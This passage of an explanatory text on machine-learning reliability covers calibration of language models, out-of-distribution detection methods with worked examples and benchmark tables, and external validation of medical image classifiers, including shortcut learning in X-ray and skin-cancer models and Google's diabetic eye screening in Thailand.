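| Vicuna | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

The temperature fitted on general data made calibration worse for two of the four models. Image classifiers have the same weakness when the data shifts, but it matters more for language models because people ask one model about everything, and no single calibration set resembles all their questions. Jin and colleagues chose these models because they were badly calibrated, so the figures don't show what is typical. All four are also small, with seven or eight billion weights.

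Jin and colleagues' method changes a model's weights during further training to make its probabilities less concentrated. On questions unlike the training data, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all four models to between 3.8% and 10.5%, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%.

Reinforcement learning can leave a model overconfident because the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Luo and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which subtracts the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result from the reward. If a model is right 60% of the time, stating 90% confidence gives an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Stating 60% gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.24, so training favours confidence that matches accuracy. Calibration after preference training remains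 an open problem, mainly on questions unlike those used to correct it.

### Setting a threshold for the household app

Suppose the developers of the household-object app fit a temperature on their own held-out photographs and report an ECE of 2%. On the 2,000 newly collected photographs, the app's accuracy is 81% but its average confidence is 88%, so the ECE is at least 7%. The evaluator refits the temperature on 1,000 of the new photographs and uses the other 1,000 to test a rule that the app names an object only when its confidence is above 80%.

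Suppose 700 photographs pass, with an average confidence of 94% and an accuracy of 93%. Users would then hear a wrong name for 49 of them, and the developers can decide whether that is acceptable for soap and for medicine bottles. The evaluator repeats the count for groups that did badly before. If 30 photographs of soap away from a sink pass and the app names only 18 correctly, the rule is unsafe for that group, even though overall accuracy is high. The test does not cover objects outside the app's 117 classes, which need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs.

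## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The household-object app must divide its probability among 117 classes, whatever the photograph shows. If soap is one of the classes and dishwasher tablets are not, the app may well call a dishwasher tablet soap, and a blind user could be hurt. The app would be safer if it refused to answer or referred the photograph to a person. To do that, it must recognise photographs unlike its training data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection, and it is one response to the 2016 demand that a model detect when it is failing.

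### New classes and new appearances

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an input can differ from the training data. They call for opposite responses. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so every answer is wrong. In a covariate shift, the class is familiar but the input looks different. For example, an app trained to recognize soap but not dishwasher tablets should refuse to name a tablet, but should still name soap photographed in a dark kitchen. A detector that flags everything unusual would refuse many photographs that the classifier gets right.

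Here, "foreign" inputs are those from classes absent from the training data. Researchers call a foreign input "near" if it resembles the training classes and "far" if it does not. For a classifier trained on soaps, a photograph of a dishwasher tablet is near and a photograph of a giraffe is far.

Every detection method gives each input a single score and flags the input if the score is below a threshold. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one. Another common measure is the miss rate, the share of foreign pictures that pass the detector when the threshold lets through 95% of the familiar ones.

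### The highest softmax probability

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested it on classifiers for images, text and speech in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their method was still hard to beat five years later.

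| Training pictures | Foreign pictures | AUROC | Average confidence on the foreign pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes, such as rooms and landscapes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from typefaces | 0.85 | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 0.90 | 91% |

The digit classifier was 91% confident, on average, about pure noise, yet confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits usually got even higher confidence. If most digits score above 99% and most noise scores around 91%, a threshold of 98% separates them well, while a threshold of 80% would miss most of the noise.

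The method was much weaker on inputs that resembled the training data. With a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the method had an AUROC of only 0.61 for telling weblog text from newspaper text, and the program's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a method that improves the softmax score without retraining, partly through temperature scaling. ODIN uses a much higher temperature than calibration needs, often 1,000.

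An example shows why a high temperature can help. Suppose a familiar picture gets scores of 10, 5 and −3 for three classes, and a foreign one gets 6, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 0.993 and 0.995, so the foreign picture looks slightly more familiar. At a temperature of 1,000, they are 0.3353 and 0.3347, and the order reverses. The ordinary softmax depends mostly on the top score's lead over the runner-up, which is 5 points for the familiar picture and 6 for the foreign one. At a high temperature, the result depends on the average lead over all the other classes, which is 9 points for the familiar picture and 6 for the foreign one.

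ODIN's other change adapts a technique from adversarial attacks. It shifts every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, whichever class that is. This tends to raise the score more for images like the training data than for others, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

The table gives miss rates for pictures from TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet. Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels.

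| Network and training pictures | Foreign pictures | Miss rate, highest softmax | Miss rate, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cropped | 38.9% | 23.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | Shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |

The often-quoted fall from 34.7% to 4.3% is among the best results, and the benefit varied a lot between networks. Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the nudge on 1,000 pictures from each foreign collection before testing on the rest. They reported that the choice of tuning pictures seemed unimportant, but a developer can't collect pictures of objects nobody has thought of. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) treated the need for foreign pictures as a flaw and changed the method to choose the size of the nudge without them.

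### Distance from the training classes

Other methods look at the features inside the network instead of its final probabilities. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) records the average features of each training class and how widely features vary around those averages. A new picture's score is minus its distance from the nearest class. If the features vary independently, the calculation is

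distance from a class = sum over features of ((feature − class average) ÷ typical spread)²

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to how much the feature usually varies. Suppose a class has an average of zero on two features, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A picture with features 3 and 0 has a squared distance of 1, and a picture with features 0 and 2 has a squared distance of 16. The second picture is closer to the average in a straight line but far more unusual for this class. The full formula also accounts for features that rise and fall together. The 2018 method calculates a distance at every layer, after slightly changing the picture to bring it closer to its nearest class, and combines the distances using fitted weights.

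### Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A classifier can be unsure because the picture is ambiguous or because it has learned too little about pictures of that kind. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from CIFAR-10. One photograph shows an animal in an odd pose, and people who labelled it split between cat and dog. More training photographs would not resolve this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric because it comes from noise in the data. The other photograph shows a ship out of the water in a dock, which CLIP mislabelled. Training on photographs of ships in docks could fix that, so the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data or knowledge.

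A single softmax probability can't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but several networks can. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes training several networks separately and averaging their probabilities. Engineers already did this to raise accuracy, and the paper tested it as a way to measure uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani's earlier method, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), requires training only one network. Engineers normally use dropout, which randomly switches off units, only during training. If they leave it on afterwards and run the same picture through the network many times, the answers vary as they would between members of an ensemble. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which weighs many plausible models instead of choosing one.

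To split the uncertainty, researchers use entropy, which is minus the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes are equally likely. For an ensemble,

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement

The average entropy measures noise, and the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty. Take two networks that must choose between cat and dog:

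| Picture | Network A | Network B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous animal | 50% cat | 50% cat | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar object | 99% cat | 1% cat | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

(The last row's figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The averaged prediction is 50% cat for both pictures, so the highest softmax probability is the same for both, and only the disagreement among the individual predictions shows which picture contains the unfamiliar object.

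Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, tested the disagreement score on networks of one design trained on CIFAR-10. In telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, the score had an AUROC of 0.835 with dropout and 0.872 with an ensemble. An alternative score that counts only whether the members choose different classes, not how confident they are, reached 0.776 with the same ensemble. They also argue that total uncertainty is the right score for deciding which familiar pictures a network should refuse to classify. For example, a doctor should look at an ambiguous scan even if the network has seen thousands like it.

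### Generative models and foreign images

A generative model learns, without labels, how probable a whole picture is, so it could be used to flag improbable pictures as unlike the training data. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) showed that this method can fail. Models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures. The paper suggests that the models captured low-level pixel statistics instead of what the pictures showed, and proves that one family of models would give the same result whatever values their weights took.

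The result is less surprising because the most probable single picture can be very different from a typical one. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small picture is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The all-zero picture has the highest likelihood, about e^1536 times that of a typical sample. Yet sampling would never produce it, because the squared values in a sample almost always sum to about 3,072, and in the all-zero picture they sum to zero.

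A detector could flag images whose sum of squared pixel values is unusual. But Li and colleagues point out that the all-zero image looks typical if the detector checks the average pixel value instead, because that average is also close to zero in real images. Someone has to choose which property to check, and the right choice depends on the kind of unfamiliar inputs the detector receives.

They also show that a better model of the familiar data can be a worse detector. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. A model that describes the familiar data perfectly gives its highest likelihood at 0 and lower values on both sides, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model wrongly centred far to the left gives lower likelihood the further right an input lies. This is the best possible ordering, and its AUROC is 0.92. The perfect model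 scores lower because it also flags familiar inputs far to the left, where foreign ones almost never occur.

### When foreign inputs are rare

Suppose the app receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show objects outside its classes. A detector that accepts 95% of the 9,900 familiar photographs wrongly flags the other 495. If it misses 30% of the 100 unfamiliar ones, it correctly flags 70. About one in eight of its 565 alarms is therefore correct.

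| Familiar inputs flagged | Foreign inputs missed | Alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 565 | 70 (12%) |
| 5% | 4.3% | 591 | 96 (16%) |
| 1% | 30% | 169 | 70 (41%) |

Cutting the miss rate to 4.3%, which ODIN reached in one test, barely changes the share of alarms that are correct, because nearly all the alarms come from familiar photographs. Flagging fewer familiar photographs raises that share much more, but with the same detector this requires a lower threshold, which makes it miss more foreign inputs.

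Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, and they also reported a measure based on the share of alarms that are correct. In some of their tests, though, about 80% of the inputs were foreign, and with that mix 98% of the alarms from the first detector in the table would be correct. An evaluator has to recalculate that figure with the share of foreign inputs expected in use.

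Whether 495 false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. An app can easily ask for another photograph. If a hospital sends every flagged scan to a specialist, the specialist may stop reading them carefully.

### The wrong questions

Li and colleagues argue that better scores can't fix these methods, because training a classifier only on familiar classes doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes unfamiliar ones. Softmax methods measure uncertainty about which familiar label to assign, and distance methods measure whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

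Their clearest example is a network trained to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, cat and truck) and then shown pictures of dogs. Anything that separates cats from vehicles, such as fur, also fits dogs, and the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

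To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues ran an oracle test on networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier to tell the features of familiar pictures from those of foreign ones, then tested it on held-out pictures. Real detectors lack this advantage because they have no access to the foreign pictures in advance. On difficult foreign collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is a little strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a more flexible one might do better.

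Another part of the error came from features that were irrelevant to the out-of-distribution images being tested. When the researchers kept only the most useful directions in feature space, chosen using those images, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But directions chosen for one out-of-distribution dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear can't know which features to use.

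Image classifiers can give low confidence to familiar inputs and high confidence to unfamiliar ones. ImageNet photographs that contain several objects get low confidence because more than one label fits. Using confidence to distinguish these photographs from out-of-distribution pictures gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got confidence as high as ordinary ImageNet pictures did. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution datasets, detectors that used the highest softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

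### Why more data does not remove the problem

Larger models and more varied training pictures help. On plant and animal photographs from the website iNaturalist, the softmax miss rate was 74% for a small ResNet and 45% for a very large network pretrained on web pictures. On foreign classes that resemble ImageNet's, the rates were 83% and 56%, respectively. For the large network, the oracle test still left an error of more than 5%. Some gains also come from having already seen the "foreign" classes, as detection improved sharply for networks pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection from which the researchers had drawn the foreign test pictures.

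Better estimates of epistemic uncertainty don't remove the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs either. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulates, because fewer models with differing predictions remain plausible. With unlimited familiar data it would vanish, even though the model could still encounter unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a Bayesian last layer that sorted pictures into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar pictures, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

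This part of the argument is weaker for deep ensembles. A last layer has few weights, so enough data determines them all. In a deep network, many settings of the weights give the same outputs on every training picture but different outputs elsewhere, so ensemble members could keep disagreeing about unfamiliar pictures however much familiar data they had. But they need not disagree, and five networks trained on airplanes, cats and trucks would probably all call a dog a cat.

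Developers can also train the classifier on outliers, which are pictures unlike its normal training data. Li and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. One, outlier exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given an outlier. This improved detection on most image collections, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on pictures of familiar classes that looked different from the training pictures. The network had learned to give uncertain predictions for these pictures too.

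The other way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They consider an extra class the most natural solution if its examples represent what the classifier will meet, but they regard this condition as unrealistic for tasks such as driving.

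### What the benchmarks support

The best reply is that a method that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if that quantity agrees with the right one often enough. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods under the same conditions in *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. For networks trained on ImageNet, the near out-of-distribution images came from classes chosen or checked to lie outside ImageNet's, and the far ones were textures and iNaturalist photographs. The figures are AUROCs.

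| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The credal wrapper also uses an ensemble, but it keeps a set of plausible probabilities for each picture instead of one average. It scores each picture by the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in that set.

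Every figure in the table is far above 0.5, and ensembles beat a single network in all four columns, so disagreement does help detect foreign inputs. Dropout, which takes much less compute to train, was no better than a single network on ImageNet and worse on CIFAR-10. The gains on near pictures were small. Even the credal wrapper, which scored 0.800, rates a foreign picture as more familiar than a familiar one one time in five.

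These results do not refute Li and colleagues, because an average over two datasets unlike the training data can't show how a detector will do on a third. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 study that their ranking of scores depends on the kind of shift. Comparisons between methods can also change from one paper to the next. The single-network method from *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* was only slightly behind the ensembles on CIFAR-10 in its own paper. In the later benchmark, by many of the same researchers, its CIFAR-10 AUROC on images far from the training data was 0.600, against 0.952 for the credal wrapper.

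Detection has improved since 2016, mostly for inputs very different from the training data and mostly because models are trained on broader data. Detecting inputs that differ only slightly from the training data remains unsolved in the systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Running the check

For the app, the evaluator photographs 200 objects that resemble its classes, such as dishwasher tablets and tins of shoe polish, and 200 that don't, such as garden tools. The developers set the detector's threshold on familiar photographs alone and must not see the evaluator's photographs until they have fixed it.

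Suppose the detector accepts 95% of the familiar photographs and flags 160 of the far objects (80%) but only 70 of the near ones (35%). The combined rate of 57.5% would not be close to either. If users' foreign photographs mostly show things found beside the familiar ones, say 90 near and 10 far in every 10,000 photographs, the detector will catch about 40 of the 100. It will also flag about 495 familiar photographs, so only about 7% of its alarms will be correct.

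The evaluator also breaks down false alarms by group. Soap photographed away from a sink belongs to a familiar class but looks unusual. If a detector flags 30% of such photographs, the system would often fail people who keep their soap elsewhere. When a particular object outside the training classes is dangerous, the surest fix is to collect photographs of it and add it as a class.

### Language models and what they do not know

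A language model that sorts text into fixed classes has the same weakness as an image classifier. Li and colleagues trained BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used its confidence to flag inputs unlike the training data. This method missed more than 80% of sentence pairs from a question-answering collection, where the task is different. It also missed more than 95% of pairs from a collection based on image captions, but that is less worrying because those pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so a good model should answer them.

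A chatbot has no fixed list of classes, and the inputs that matter most are questions it can't answer correctly. Semantic entropy, which Hofman and colleagues include in their package, is one way to find them. The software asks the model the same question several times, uses another model to group answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups. If nine of ten answers name Paris in different words and one names Lyon, the entropy is 0.33. If the ten answers have five different meanings, each given twice, it is 1.61. Counting distinct wordings instead would make the model look uncertain about the first question too.

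Answers can also vary because the question is ambiguous. "When did the war end?" has many correct answers, and the model may know them all. A technique called input clarification rewrites the question in several more precise ways. If the model answers each version consistently, the ambiguity caused the variation. If its answers to a single version still vary, the model probably lacks the knowledge.

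A model can also abstain on its own by answering "I don't know", but its training has to make that worthwhile. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above c ÷ (1 + c). With a penalty of 3 points, the model should abstain unless it is at least 75% likely to be right. Rewards for reasoning tasks usually include no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

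Semantic entropy reveals gaps in a language model's knowledge only when those gaps make its answers vary. If a false date appears on thousands of web pages, a model trained on them may give that date every time, so the entropy is zero. Similarly, the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could not tell dogs from cats.

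## Testing medical image classifiers at other hospitals

Hospitals differ in their scanners, their patients, and how staff position patients and label images, and a medical image classifier can learn from all of these differences. The standard check is external validation, which tests the classifier on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data. One of the best-known claims of expert-level performance was made without external validation.

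### Claims of expert-level performance

In 2016 Google researchers reported that a network could detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, about as well as eye specialists. Similar claims followed for skin cancer and chest X-rays. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a network called CheXNeXt with nine radiologists on 420 X-rays. CheXNeXt did better than the radiologists on one of 14 findings and worse on three, with no significant difference on the other ten. It read the set in 1.5 minutes, while the radiologists took 240.

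With only 420 X-rays in the test, "no significant difference" from radiologists was a weak standard. For fibrosis (scarring of the lungs), CheXNeXt had an AUC of 0.806 and the radiologists 0.897, but the researchers still counted it as radiologist-level because the interval around the difference just included zero. All the X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, which had supplied the training data.

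### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Two weeks earlier, in the same journal, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) had published *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, the first study they knew of to test X-ray classifiers at outside hospitals. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using data from the NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and measured its AUC on patients it had not seen.

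| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

In three of the five comparisons between familiar and new hospitals, the AUC was significantly lower at the new one. The other two comparisons involved Indiana, which had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to detect a modest drop.

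The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but only 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. A classifier can do better on a mixture than on either part if it can identify which source an image came from.

### Why sorting by hospital scores so well

Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones.

| | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia |
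|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 | 27,881 |
| NIH | 1,353 | 110,767 |

A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score than every NIH one would have an AUC of 0.857 for pneumonia. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. Among pairs of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, the program would order 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% correctly. In another 25.2% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 0.731 + 0.126 = 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test set, where the mix was slightly different.

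The same arithmetic accounts for the network's own score. Suppose the program also orders the X-rays within each hospital as well as the network did. The tied pairs consist of 18.4% from Mount Sinai and 6.8% from the NIH, so the AUC becomes

0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929

This almost equals the measured 0.931. The network scored as if it had sorted the X-rays by hospital first and looked for pneumonia second.

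Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH X-rays, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital's identity, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

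To test whether differences in pneumonia rates caused the inflated scores, the researchers built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate at each hospital varied from set to set. The third column below gives the result of the calculation above for a program that knows only the hospital.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, same two hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
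|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The internal score rose as the hospital became more predictive of the disease. When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the internal score was a good estimate of the score at Indiana. The drop at Indiana from 0.732 to 0.641 is less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of about 0.09.

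Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken on the wards from those in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The emergency department also stored its images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images.

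Shortcuts do not explain every difference between the hospitals. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's showed outpatients. An X-ray from Mount Sinai was also labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.815 can still be of little use in practice. For the network trained on both sources, catching 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases meant also flagging about 2,900 of the 3,768 X-rays without pneumonia, so about one in 77 flagged patients had the disease.

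### Ink on skin and letters on X-rays

Dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how the ink affected a skin cancer classifier trained on more than 120,000 pictures and already approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the inked pictures to the mole.

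| Pictures | Melanomas found | Harmless moles flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Inked, then cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

Ink in the pictures more than tripled the false alarms but lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. It raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, which pushed many harmless moles over the threshold while largely preserving the ranking. A clinic that looked only at the AUC would have missed most of the problem. The researchers suspected that many melanomas in the training pictures were marked with ink, but did not confirm it.

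The problem was worse with COVID-19, because many teams in 2020 took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on X-rays collected this way. Their 408 positive X-rays came mostly from figures in scientific publications, and their negative ones came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. The networks did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays also did badly elsewhere, although their positive and negative X-rays came from the same region.

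Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, so the researchers swapped the letters between an X-ray from a COVID-19-positive patient and one from a negative patient. The swap multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative patient and divided them by about 280 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

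A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used classifiers that each looked for one kind of shortcut. The classifiers detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three had supplied the positive Valencia X-rays, so a collection that passes this test can still introduce shortcuts when developers combine it with another.

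External validation does not catch every shortcut, because a shortcut that also works at the new hospital will not lower the score there. For example, DeGrave and colleagues found that the patient's position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets.

### Subtypes hidden within a label

Some shortcuts work at almost every hospital because they come from medical practice. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a network that looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that most of the cases it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain.

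| Collapsed lungs | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |
| All | 0.87 | not given |

(If both groups had faced the same comparison X-rays, the overall AUC would be their weighted average, about 0.91, so the comparison sets probably differed.)

The network did worst on patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most needed it because the condition can kill, whereas a treated collapsed lung is usually under control. An emergency department would probably see an AUC closer to 0.77, because its patients arrive without drains. CheXNeXt matched radiologists on collapsed lungs, with an AUC of 0.944 against 0.940, but it was trained on the same NIH collection, so drains may have raised its score too.

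Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unlabelled subtypes "hidden stratification". They found them in hip X-rays as well, where a network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which doctors are also more likely to miss. They compared three ways to look for hidden subtypes:

- An expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels them in the test set. This misses any subtype that the expert does not think of.
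- An expert looks through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. Rare subtypes are easy to miss.
- Software groups the test pictures by the network's internal features and compares the error rates of the groups. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the pictures in the group with many errors and 84% in the group with few. On X-rays of arms and hands, the method barely separated the subtypes.

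Hidden failures remain a problem in medical image classification. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting patients by recorded attributes cannot reveal failures caused by unrecorded image properties. It adds that grouping by internal features also works poorly, because training teaches networks to ignore such properties. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that group DRO and last-layer retraining can protect a weak group only after someone has identified it.

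### Screening in Thai clinics

A classifier can also fail in use while its diagnoses remain accurate. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen for diabetic eye disease and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away to be read, which could take up to ten weeks. Google equipped 11 clinics with a system that had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*.

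According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, Google's eye-screening system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Its designers had set it to refuse poor pictures to protect its accuracy, and nurses often worked in bad light with dozens of patients an hour. If the system needs a usable picture of each eye, a rejection rate of one in five leaves between 20% and 40% of patients without a result. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in the first two hours. Another nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own, and the researchers thought the system made her even faster.

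The system referred its doubtful cases to people, as recommended in the 2016 safety agenda, but the clinics did not have enough people to review them.

Google also ran a larger study in Thailand, described in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. Between December 2018 and March 2020 the system gave immediate results for 7,651 patients and was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients to a specialist, including those with unusable pictures or poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every picture as a precaution, so the study did not show what would happen without them. A commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, raises open questions about the practical benefits, such as whether immediate results make patients more likely to attend referral appointments. Google has since reported more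 than 600,000 screenings with its retinal model worldwide.

### Running an external validation

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a pneumonia classifier whose developer reports that it detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 85% of patients without pneumonia. The evaluator first asks which hospitals and scanners supplied the training data and confirms that this hospital was not among them. The test should then use every suitable X-ray from several months, because hand-picked clear cases make any classifier look better.

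The number of sick patients limits the precision of the test. Measuring a detection rate near 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 patients with pneumonia, which means 2,800 X-rays if 5% of patients have it and 14,000 if 1% do, as in the Indiana data. Radiologists should label the X-rays without seeing the classifier's answers, and the evaluator should use the developer's threshold unchanged.

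Suppose the hospital collects 3,000 X-rays, 150 of them with pneumonia.

| | Expected from the developer's figures | Found at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases detected | 135 | 131 |
| False alarms | 428 | 855 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 24% | 13% |

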